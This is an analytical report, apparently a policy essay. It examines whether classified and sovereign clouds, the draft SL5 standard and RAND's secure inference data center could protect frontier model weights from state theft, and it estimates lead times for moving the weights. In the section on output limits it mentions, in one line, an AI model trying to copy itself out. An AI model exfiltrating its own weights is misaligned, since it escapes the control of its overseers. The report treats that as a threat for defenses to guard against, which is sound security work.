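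Germany's counterpart to Bleu is Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP set up to run Microsoft's technology for German public bodies. SAP announced the plan in early 2022. Delos follows requirements from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, rather than SecNumCloud. The BSI is more relaxed than ANSSI about American ownership. Its president welcomed Amazon's cloud region in Brandenburg and said the agency was contributing to the design.

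### Australia's Top Secret cloud

Australia followed the American precedent much more closely. In July 2024 its government announced that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for the country's defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. The government planned to have it in service in 2027.

That target is 30 to 41 months after the announcement, depending on the month. The government allowed this much time when its supplier had already opened three classified regions in the United States and the two countries' intelligence agencies had worked together for decades. The work could take more or less time than planned.

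Australia also defines sovereignty differently from France. The data will stay in Australia, but an American company supplies the technology. This is reasonable for a country that already shares much of its intelligence with Washington and worries mainly about other states. The Australian project is a more useful model than SecNumCloud for a developer that fears theft by one of those states, because it must protect Top Secret material.

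### What NATO approved

In September 2026 Amazon became the first cloud provider approved to handle NATO Restricted information in every member state. Headlines made this sound like a major security clearance. *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker 2026) calls the information "sensitive data", which is accurate but leaves the degree of sensitivity unclear.

NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, below Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. NATO's own rules don't require a personal clearance to read information at this level. Amazon had to meet D32, a technical directive on using the public cloud for this information, so the approved services aren't air-gapped. Amazon can offer them in any of its 15 regions in NATO countries, all of which also serve ordinary customers.

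*AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Spain's National Cryptologic Center assessed Amazon's services against the directive. NATO then approved the findings and shared them with all its members. As with inheritance in the American system, the other countries don't have to repeat the review. Each customer must still get its own system accredited, and each government keeps its own process for that.

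Something similar could save time if several allies wanted to host the same frontier model. But they would need a shared standard for a much higher security level, and states are more reluctant to rely on one another's checks when the secrets are more valuable.

### An American model in Brandenburg

Suppose a US developer installs a finished frontier model in Amazon's Brandenburg region for European officials to use. The region meets most definitions of a sovereign cloud. How well would it protect the model's weights?

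Whatever region the cloud is in, the US government could still get the model weights from the developer, which keeps the originals in the United States. German authorities would also have power over a building that contains a copy. If an American developer uses a European sovereign cloud, a European government could therefore compel access to the weights, in addition to the US government.

Thieves could try to steal the model's weights in several ways. Amazon says its hardware prevents anyone, including its own staff, from accessing data on the servers it rents out, which would block an important route if true. But the residence rule applies to Amazon's operators, not its customers' employees. The developer's engineers could manage the model from California, and a hacker who took over one of their accounts might be able to copy the weights without any involvement from Amazon's staff. Officials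 would also send their questions over a network connected to the internet, so a flaw in the developer's software could expose the model.

Amazon's managers in Germany could shut the model down immediately, and so could a court with jurisdiction over them. The US government couldn't easily switch off a region designed to run independently, but it might forbid Amazon and the developer from sending new chips, software or versions of the model. The existing copy would keep working for a while, though the developer could prevent this by making its software check for a valid license.

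Moving the model to S3NS would change some of this, because a French-controlled company would run the servers and Google isn't supposed to have any technical means of obtaining the data. But S3NS was still preparing its generative AI services when it qualified, so the developer might have to install more of its own software. The developer would still have its originals in the United States, and its engineers could still lose their passwords.

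Unlike a classified region, a sovereign region is online and has no citizenship rule for customers, so a developer could also use it to serve the public or let foreign researchers train models there, if it had enough chips. However, the internet connection and lack of a citizenship rule also make it a poor defense against a capable state.

### The dispute over the CLOUD Act

Most of the argument about American clouds in Europe concerns the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. The law requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid legal order, even if it stores the data abroad.

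The law hardly matters for the weights in the Brandenburg example, because the US could order the developer to produce them. It does matter for the questions that European officials type into the model, and it would matter for the weights of a European developer such as Paris-based Mistral, one of the region's launch partners.

American providers argue that the act doesn't allow unlimited access, since investigators need a proper order and a company can challenge it in court. Amazon has said that no US request since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, had led it to disclose business or government content stored outside the US. It also stresses that the managers of its European companies must obey European law. Its technical argument is that it can't disclose data it is unable to read. Customers can encrypt their data and control the keys, and Amazon designs its servers to keep its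 own staff out.

Critics reply that the test is control, and that a parent company can usually make its subsidiary act. In June 2025, Microsoft executive Anton Carniaux told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. A buyer's guide published in November 2026 graded seven of the largest cloud companies on 40 services, and Anthony reports that none of the companies had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

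The critics are right about the legal question. A German subsidiary with European managers could make an American order slower and more awkward to enforce, but Amazon can't promise that a US court will treat the subsidiary as outside Amazon's control. The technical safeguards are stronger than the legal ones, particularly for stored files. They protect a running AI model less well, because the weights and users' questions have to be decrypted on the chips, and customers then depend on Amazon's hardware working as Amazon says it does.

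The French rules avoid much of the problem by limiting foreign ownership and foreign access. Abilian describes the immunity of S3NS as structural and not absolute, though ANSSI has attested to its protection.

### How the lead times compare

The table gives the main intervals outside the United States.

| Cloud | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Announcement, October 2023 | Opening, January 2026 | 27 |
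| S3NS | Creation of the company, 2022 | SecNumCloud qualification, December 2025 | 36–47 |
| Bleu | Creation of the company, January 2024 | General availability, October 2026 | 33 |
| Free Pro's private cloud | Start of its efforts to qualify | SecNumCloud qualification, announced December 2026 | More than 24 |
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | Announcement, July 2024 | Planned service, 2027 | 30–41 |

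These waits are at least as long as many of the American ones, even though the European clouds didn't need SCIFs or an air gap. Amazon switched on its first Top Secret region 18 months after winning the contract, and Microsoft got its Secret regions approved 29 months after announcing them.

Some of the difference comes from when companies chose to announce their plans. Amazon had good reason to announce its European region early, because customers there were deciding whether to trust American providers. The 27 months between that announcement and the opening are therefore probably closer to the true lead time than the gaps between its US announcements and openings.

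The rest of the delay seems to come from necessary work. S3NS and Bleu had to hire staff, set up data centers and learn to independently run another company's cloud. Google's engineers had to find and remove the connections between their software and the rest of Google's systems. An AI developer that wanted an independent operator to run its model would have less of this work to do, but it would still have to hand over its serving software and teach the operator to maintain it.

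A developer could rent servers in Brandenburg now, but they would come without an air gap or cleared operators. An allied government that wanted both would need something like the Australian cloud, for which Australia allowed about three years.

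## Whether classified-cloud security would protect model weights

Officials wrote the rules for classified clouds with documents, databases and intelligence reports in mind. These clouds are a precedent for securely hosting frontier models only if the same measures would also protect model weights. The measures would largely protect a finished model that only officials use, but they would be less effective for a model in training and would barely help protect a model that the public also uses.

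### How weights differ from secret documents

| | Secret documents | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One page can hold a valuable secret | Terabytes |
| Who has to see the contents | Everyone who uses them | Almost nobody |
| Use | People open them when they need them | Chips read them constantly |
| What a thief gains from one copy | The facts in that document | The whole model |
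| How long secrecy matters | Sometimes decades | Probably until better models are widely available |

Model weights are hard to steal partly because of their size. A spy can memorize or photograph a page, but not two trillion numbers. Users also never need to see the weights. Somebody has to read a secret report for it to be useful, and every reader could leak it, whereas officials who use an AI model need only its answers. An operator could therefore, in principle, keep the weights on machines that no person can copy them from.

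A running model needs its weights decrypted on the chips for as long as it runs, whereas a document can stay encrypted until someone opens it. A hacker who controls the servers therefore has plenty of time to copy the weights. Agencies also limit the damage from leaks by dividing their secrets into compartments, but a developer can't do this with a model, because one complete copy gives a thief everything. Half a copy is probably worth very little, though, so slowing a thief down can be almost as good as stopping him.

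A developer's training methods are much more like ordinary secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned the latest methods could save years of work. The methods exist in code, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are short enough to leak in a conversation.

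Compartments and strict vetting are well suited to protecting a developer's secret methods, since agencies developed them to protect similar secrets. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with researchers' daily work more than weight security does. A developer that moved only its weights into a classified region would leave its methods outside.

### What the SL5 draft keeps, adds and leaves open

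The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 is a detailed attempt to adapt classified practice to AI. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank, among others, senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse the result. This first version covers only the measures that take longest to prepare.

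| Area | Kept from classified practice | Added for AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An air gap, with encrypted links between sites | "Weight enclaves" with a physical limit on outgoing data | Whether long-distance links can resist a state |
| Buildings | A subset of ICD 705, including shielding and alarms | Shielded racks for machines that handle protected weights | Whether a company's approval of its own building means much |
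| Chips | Supply-chain checks | AI chips that don't trust the computer they are installed in | Whether such chips will be available in time |
| People | Vetting, monitoring and two-person control | Five tiers of vetting, based on access to the model | Whether private vetting is enough, and how to vet foreign staff |
| Incoming data | Isolation and scanning for malicious code | Screening for material that could corrupt a model | Whether reliable screening is possible |

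Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on IL6 but haven't yet compared the two in detail. An unfinished prototype, *SL5 Control Catalog*, also starts from IL6, changing some controls and adding others. A region with an IL6 authorization should therefore already meet some of SL5's requirements, but the authorization alone wouldn't be enough to reach SL5.

How much of ICD 705 a developer needs depends on which threats it wants to guard against. Some developers may worry only about stolen weights, while others may also want to prevent sabotage or the theft of algorithms.

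The draft is stricter than classified practice in places. Ordinary SCIF rules require a physically protected cable route only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires one for traffic from a weight enclave even if it is encrypted. Only staff in the highest vetting tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the two-person rule alone would require about ten people for each hall.

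### Limiting how much data can leave

Weight enclaves are the draft's most useful addition. These enclaves, inside the developer's large air-gapped research network, would hold the machines with direct access to protected weights. Researchers could send requests to an enclave, but only tested and digitally signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary would also limit how much data can leave per day, so even a thief who had beaten every other defense would need a long time to get the weights out. The limit would do little to protect documents, because a valuable secret can be very short.

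Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a specific limit, but we can estimate how well one would work using the earlier two-terabyte model and the same numbers of users and tokens. We assume that one token in ten belongs to an answer, each token takes four bytes, and the limit is just high enough to let all the answers out.

| Users | Answers per day | Time to send out the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 officials, light use | 0.4 GB | About 14 years |
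| 10,000 officials, heavy use with agents | 4 GB | About 16 months |
| 100 million members of the public | 400 GB | 5 days |

These times are for a thief who uses the entire connection, which would cut off every user and alert the operator. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need ten times as long. By then, a model stolen from the service for officials would probably be obsolete. Stealing one from the public service would take only 50 days, though the developer could lengthen this by splitting the service between sites with separate limits. A thief could shorten all these times by reducing the precision of the weights before sending them.

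The method therefore suits a model for officials much better than one for the public. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. They suggest ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. An output limit would also slow down an AI model that tried to copy itself out. They expect later versions of the standard to address that threat more directly.

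Training is harder. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted drives. But some companies now train one model at several sites that constantly exchange data. Microsoft, for instance, connects data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables for this purpose, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention, as a speculative idea, synchronizing the sites once a day by delivering drives.

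### Chips and incoming data

An AI chip gets its work from the host, the ordinary processor in its server. An attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the chip's memory. Classified regions deal with this risk partly by requiring security clearances for the people who run the servers. The draft would also have the chip itself block the host's access to its memory. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt anything it sends back. Chips would also encrypt the data they exchange with one another.

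Commercial chips don't fully do this yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection still depends on the host's processor, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs aren't intended to stop physical attacks. Buyers can't add the missing features later, because chipmakers have to design them into the silicon.

Even with better chips, an attacker might combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights. One possible solution is to run only fixed programs that engineers have checked for such leaks. This should be practical for a finished model, but would be much harder for researchers who constantly change their code.

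Training also needs a steady supply of outside data. Staff at a classified region can scan imported files for viruses, but a text file without malicious code can still teach a model bad behavior. The draft requires developers to isolate and screen all incoming data, but says that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### A data center that only answers questions

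RAND proposed a building with a much narrower purpose in August 2026. The "secure inference data center" in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) would run models that developers have already trained, and RAND intends it to meet SL5. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitions.** Engineers divide the system into separate zones, so that a hacker who breaks into one can't automatically reach the others.
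- **One-way links.** Data crosses certain boundaries only through data diodes.
- **Formal verification.** Engineers prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data between zones work as specified.

Diodes alone can't solve the problem, because a model is useless if its answers can't leave, and a path that lets answers out might also let weights out. The verified rules are supposed to prevent this. But a proof covers only what engineers included in the specification, so it might not help against a chip that someone tampered with at the factory. Formal verification is also difficult for large, complicated systems, which is a good reason to leave out every nonessential feature, as RAND recommends.

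Keeping the design this simple would mean fixed software, limited connections and physical access for only a few people. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it isn't suitable for general use. The restrictions rule out training and most research, and would make a public chatbot impractical.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a set of slides from a separate design exercise. They accepted delays and interruptions in service, no networking, and as few people on site as possible. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This is a problem for the argument from precedent, because a classified region is a general-purpose cloud with many added controls.

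In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It now says companies can build secure inference data centers with proven technologies. This doesn't contradict its earlier judgment, because inference is the easiest task to secure. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so it hasn't yet shown that a complete facility works.

### Gaps in the existing standards

Classified regions also rely on general security standards that may not fit AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reviewed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, the catalog of controls behind IL6. It found that they work well in their intended settings but were not designed for AI training.

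Traditional security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a data center, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips, at speeds that can make inspection infeasible. Administrators control the servers and update their built-in software through a management network, and a hacker who took it over could compromise the whole cluster. Developers also save "checkpoints" during training so that they can recover from failures, and each one is a portable copy of the model.

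A classified region wouldn't solve these problems automatically. It would protect better against electromagnetic leaks, which standards outside classified work rarely cover adequately, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation recommends adapting SP 800-53 to AI instead of starting again, and the SL5 draft takes the same approach.

Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specifically for AI data center security. They also note that hardware at the largest sites fails daily, or sometimes hourly, so a secure hall would constantly need cleared or escorted technicians. They add that sensitive data can remain in a chip's memory after a job ends, where the next customer might find it.

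Their analysis leaves out buildings, staff and most of the supply chain, which NIST will cover separately. Classified practice is strongest on buildings and staff, so it could fill much of the gap. The final NIST guidelines won't automatically apply to national security systems, but they could still affect AI companies. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidelines may end up in federal contracts.

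TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centers nor AI labs secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. The organization behind the SL5 draft agrees that current best practice is inadequate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

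A classified region would very likely be an improvement on these facilities. That is a much lower standard than SL5.

### Leaks by insiders and failures of air gaps

Several people with clearances have taken large numbers of secrets from classified systems without having to break in from outside. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took Top Secret files in 2013. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, who did technical work for the Air National Guard, was sharing secrets in an online chat group.

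The size of a model's weights wouldn't necessarily stop an insider from stealing them. In 2016 investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had roughly 50 terabytes of data. Not all of it was secret, but 25 copies of a two-terabyte model would fit in the same space. Two-person control and strict limits on portable drives are therefore as important for weights as for documents.

Air gaps have failed too. In 2008 malicious software on a USB drive infected classified US military networks. The Stuxnet worm later damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. In both cases the attackers mainly succeeded in getting software in. Getting terabytes of data out is harder because the software has no internet connection to send it over. An air gap should protect weights better against remote theft than against sabotage, and it does little against an insider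 who copies them onto a drive.

No foreign state is widely known to have stolen large amounts of data from the American cloud companies' classified regions. This is encouraging, but thefts can stay secret or go unnoticed. The CIA learned that someone had taken its hacking tools from an internal network only when WikiLeaks published some of them about a year later. The agency's review concluded that if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them, the CIA might still not have known.

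The lack of known thefts is reassuring only to the extent that thefts become public. If ten thefts had succeeded and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 percent chance that outsiders had heard of none. If each had a 50 percent chance, that would fall to 0.1 percent. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought most serious state attacks stay secret, so the 10 percent figure is probably closer to the truth.

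The known cases show that clearances and air gaps sometimes fail, but not how often. They probably overrepresent people who leak to the press, since spies try to stay unnoticed. Intelligence agencies know about more failures than the public does, yet they have kept using air gaps and moved more data into classified clouds. This is some evidence that they think the protection works, though they may have no better option.

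Incident reporting could make AI companies' own security record more informative. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Department of Homeland Security require relevant AI data centers to report cyber incidents, or that the government set up a voluntary channel for sharing intelligence with them. Officials could then learn which defenses fail, even if they kept the details from the public.

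### A model is as safe as its least protected copy

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose a developer serves the public from commercial data centers, where a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and then adds a copy in a classified region, where the chance is 1 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of theft rises to 10.9 percent. It falls to 1 percent only if the developer removes every copy outside the region.

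These percentages are made up, but the conclusion holds for any others, because a new copy of the weights can't make the existing ones safer. Agencies still have good reason to pay for a copy in a classified cloud, since it can protect the questions officials ask and any extra training on secret data.

Copies of a frontier model can be in many places. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and partners with the three largest cloud companies. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack author elsiejang1, describes this as a concern because weights are "only as secure as the least secure chip or data center" that runs them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

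The problem is smaller for a model the developer hasn't released. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to become more valuable for a company's own research than for sale to customers. A developer could keep its strongest model in an isolated facility and sell access to a weaker one. It would lose the revenue from selling the stronger model. It would also have to train that model in the same facility or an equally secure one, because checkpoints stored elsewhere would be easier to steal.

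A developer could also withdraw a model from public use later and move it into a classified region. This would protect the weights only if no one had already stolen them and the developer found and deleted every other copy, including backups and checkpoints.

Public access also leaves a model open to distillation, no matter how well its weights are protected. In September 2026, US agencies accused companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Stolen weights would still be more useful to those companies, since a distilled model usually reproduces only some of the original's abilities.

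A developer that still serves the public should therefore start with the least protected copies of its weights. It can take weights off laptops, delete old checkpoints and stop using its least secure data centers without waiting for a clearance or a new building.

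## Weeks, months or years: a schedule for moving frontier weights

The argument from precedent assumes that a developer or government could have the protection ready in time once it saw the need. We can test that assumption with rough calculations based on how long real projects took.

### The formula

Builders, investigators and chip suppliers can all work at the same time, so the lead time depends mostly on the slowest of them:

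L = max(B, P, H) + A

- L is the lead time.
- B is the time to build a data hall and get it accredited.
- P is the time to clear the people.
- H is the time to obtain the hardware, mainly AI chips.
- A is the testing and approval that can't happen until everything else is in place.

The protection is ready in time if L is no longer than the warning the developer gets.

The formula doesn't include the time needed to get a sponsor and a contract. The CIA's and the Pentagon's purchases suggest adding eight to 16 months if there is no standing contract. The formula also treats the three tasks as independent, although nobody can install chips in a hall without power and a company needs its own clearance before most of its staff can get theirs.

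The formula also doesn't show how the risk of delay grows with the number of tasks. If each of three independent tasks has an even chance of finishing within a year, the chance that all three do is only one in eight. Finally, L is the time to create one protected copy of a model, and doesn't include finding and deleting the other copies.

### Three cases

The table applies the formula to three situations. In the first, a developer puts a finished model into a classified region that has idle chips and an authorized AI service. In the second, the region needs a new hall before thousands of officials can use the model heavily. In the third, the developer wants a new site for training. All figures are in months.

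| Case | B | P | H | A | Lead time | After a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing region, idle chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1–7 | 1–7 | About 1 |
| Existing region, new hall | 12–24 | 8 | 9–13 | 1–5 | 13–29 | 1–17 |
| New training site | 30–42 | 8 | 9–13 | 5–8 | 35–50 | 23–38 |

In the first case, all of the time goes to approval and testing, which took from five weeks for GPT-5.2 to at most six and a half months for Grok. The developer doesn't wait for clearances because the cloud company's cleared staff run the model.

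Building takes most of the time in the second case. The 12-to-24-month estimate is for secure space in general and includes accrediting the hall. The hardware figure is how long Amazon's classified customers have waited for chips that its commercial customers already had, so it only roughly approximates delivery time.

Construction matters even more in the third case, mainly because of the time needed to secure power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that an ordinary 100-megawatt AI data center in the US starts operating after 18 months if it generates its own power, or 30 months if it uses the grid. It assumes that reaching full capacity takes another year. In data on 20 American projects, the averages were 13 and 25 months. Carnegie chose longer estimates because the wait for grid connections is growing and unusually fast projects may be overrepresented in the data.

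Even so, 30 to 42 months is probably optimistic for a secure training site. That estimate doesn't allow for secure construction, and the Texas campus used earlier for comparison has more than twice as much power.

The eight-month figure for people is misleading in the third case, because many of the researchers would be foreign nationals who can't get a clearance at all. Hardware could also become the slowest part if the developer insists on chips with all the security features in the draft SL5 standard, because chipmakers would need years to design those chips.

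These results roughly match real projects. Amazon needed 10 to 18 months to start its first service for the CIA on a site that already had power, and Australia allowed 30 to 41 months for its Top Secret cloud.

With six months' warning, a developer would probably succeed in the first case and fail in the other two. Two years would often be enough for a new hall, but not for a new training site.

### What a one-year head start buys

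The last column of the table is for a developer that starts everything a year before the decision to move. In the first case, the developer can spend that year signing agreements, getting its software approved and preparing a version of the model that runs on the region's chips. It then only has to bring in the latest weights. In the third case, the developer finishes a year earlier but still waits about two to three years.

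Starting early saves time only if the company starts the slowest task. In the second case, a company that spends the year getting staff security clearances saves no time, because the hall still takes longest. If it starts the hall a year early but leaves the staff and chips until the decision, it saves three to 11 months rather than the full year, because it then has to wait for the chips.

Preparing early is also expensive. At the price implied by Amazon's government expansion, the 13-megawatt hall for heavy official use would cost about $500 million and a 240-megawatt training site about $9 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a similar price of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt and points out that the chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

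It therefore makes sense to build the hall early and buy the chips late, as long as the supplier can guarantee delivery. Buying late also avoids losing revenue on idle chips. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a cloud company initially earns about $10 an hour from a Grace Blackwell chip and uses it 70 percent of the time. At those rates, leaving the 5,600 chips needed for heavy official use idle would cost about $340 million a year in lost revenue. A company could avoid most of this loss by using the hall for commercial work until the government needed it.

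### What an emergency could compress

Governments and companies have already used several shortcuts, each of which meant accepting a risk.

| Shortcut | Precedent | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Work during a contract dispute | The CIA let Amazon's work resume in March 2013, about three months before GAO ruled on IBM's protest | The work may be wasted |
| Skip a test | The CIA accredits some spaces without TEMPEST testing if companies build them to its standards | Signals may leak without anyone noticing |
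| Approve a system temporarily | Microsoft's Secret regions had a temporary authorization before the full one of March 2020 | Customers may use the system before assessors find its weaknesses |
| Let people start early | About 80 percent of people start work after a preliminary check, which takes around 24 days for more sensitive positions | Investigators may discover a problem after the person has had access |
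| Build before the permits arrive | xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data center before it had formal air permits, according to the Carnegie Endowment | Pollution, lawsuits or an order to stop |

Most of these shortcuts speed up contracts, clearances and approvals, so they would help most in the first case, where approval is the main delay. In the second case, a new hall would still take 12 to 24 months even if clearances and the final approval were instant.

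Commercial companies have found ways to build faster. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter from Ambition Capital, reports that xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, and that Meta put up five large fabric halls in about three months, whereas a conventional building takes 18 to 36 months. If these figures are right, installing chips is quick and most of the delay comes from supplying power and constructing the building.

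A fabric hall couldn't meet the SCIF standard. In a war, a government might still put shielded racks in one on a military base and rely on soldiers to keep people out. It would accept a greater risk of eavesdropping and tampering to save a year or more.

Power is harder to arrange quickly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists other causes of delay, including permits, scarce components, a shortage of skilled workers and local bans on new data centers. The federal government could waive some of its own reviews and use emergency powers to put its orders ahead of other customers', but it couldn't quickly train more electricians.

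Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID vaccines, is an argument for preparing early rather than for relying on an emergency to shorten the schedule. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says the first vaccine took nine months, compared with an average of ten years for new drugs. But scientists had worked on the underlying technology for many years before the pandemic. The program also saved time by paying for manufacturing before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, so much of the risk was financial. The equivalent for AI would be to build data halls before anyone knew whether a model needed them.

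Shortcuts are also more dangerous when an adversary expects them. A rushed project would have to hire builders and operators quickly, giving a foreign intelligence service a good opportunity to place someone inside.

### The six-month activation target

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the activation target as three to six months.

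Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers must start now because they can't add secure buildings, suitable chips or a vetting program at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this, saying that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later.

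A six-month target leaves time for little more than final testing and approval, so the halls, chips and vetted staff would have to be almost ready on the day of the decision. By the estimates above, a developer that began a new training site in December 2026 would have the first part ready between November 2028 and February 2030, and the whole site between November 2029 and February 2031. To meet the target for its full research program, the developer would probably have to adapt halls already under construction.

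Even meeting the target might be too late to protect automated AI research. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, and her colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that the effort was probably about three years late but could still succeed.

The biggest objection is that a developer would have to pay for an option it might never use, while a competitor spent the same money on more chips. Thiergart suggests that the government could reward developers that reach a given security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

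But no one has yet shown that a developer can make the switch in six months. The group is building prototypes with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for a research training program. A full rehearsal with a real research team would be much better evidence than a prototype.

### Nevo's national sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center for AI and security, proposes a two-to-three-year national program, led by the White House, to protect AI models. If national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, Nevo writes, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". Nevo doesn't expect companies to solve the problem alone, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind if it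 invests in security and its competitors don't.

The plan for buildings has three stages:

1. Agencies study what an SL5 data center would need and whether they could convert any existing sites.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department supports small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't do large-scale training. These would host government work and serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out to need protection after training.
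3. The government and companies build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them, much as they do at the national laboratories.

Nevo also suggests that the government consider a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. This could shorten the wait for hardware, but officials would have to keep replacing the stock because AI chips, unlike oil, don't stay useful for decades.

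This plan's weakness is that training comes last. If the study and pilots took two years and a large site took another three to four, the site would open five or six years after the start. The government could shorten this by securing land and power for the site during the pilots. Nevo's order still makes sense, because a finished model is the easiest to protect and the pilots would be useful even if the government never built a large site.

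Some preparation has begun. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo says RAND has given the government and frontier developers recommendations for building data centers that could resist the most capable states. RAND's design for a secure inference data center would suit the pilot stage, but there is no sign yet that anyone has paid to build one.

### Waiting for a government takeover

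Some people expect the government to take over if frontier models become critical to national security. They think developers needn't prepare much, because the state already has guards, secure sites and access to intelligence records.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual version. Companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their models, and the requirements could become stricter as the models improved. At the upper end of SL4 and at SL5, companies might need help from intelligence and security agencies. The paper also proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. This plan is much more plausible than a sudden seizure, partly because officials would get to know the systems before a crisis.

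A sudden takeover would be difficult because the government doesn't own the necessary equipment. In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the former NSA official Vinh X. Nguyen writes that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Taking control of a commercial data center wouldn't shield its walls or give its staff security clearances, and some researchers might resign.

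Supporters could reply that a government can quickly order steps that a company would resist. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials might also be able to order a developer to delete spare copies of its model weights and move the rest out of its least secure data centers.

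Those orders could reduce the risk of theft within days or weeks, well before a new hall was ready. A takeover might therefore work for a finished model that could move into an existing region. It would be a bad plan for a model still in training, because the government would have to either stop the training or let it continue in a building that wasn't secure enough.

### Whether isolation costs too much

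Others think a developer could never do competitive research under this much security, however long it prepared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss limiting remote work, travel and communication to protect a developer's methods, and say that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. Thiergart concedes much of this. She said in her talk that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that compartmentalizing information in the usual way would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that engineers don't want to move to data centers in the desert. She wants new arrangements designed for AI companies instead of copies of the government's.

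Suppose isolation slows a developer's research by a quarter. After a year, the developer is three months behind an otherwise equal competitor. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, isolation is worthwhile for the developer only if it prevents a theft that had at least a 50 percent chance of happening that year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could reasonably refuse to isolate its research even when isolation would benefit the public, because the developer isn't counting the harm a stolen model could do to others.

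How much isolation hinders work also depends on what the developer is protecting. Officials who already work on closed networks lose very little if a finished model runs there too. Researchers would lose more, but they could use the company's own AI models behind the air gap, so they would have better tools than most programmers who lack internet access. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to work behind the air gap.

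Nevo answers that having the option to isolate a model reduces productivity only once the developer uses that option. This is a good answer for buildings and chips but a weaker one for staff, who would need vetting and practice beforehand.

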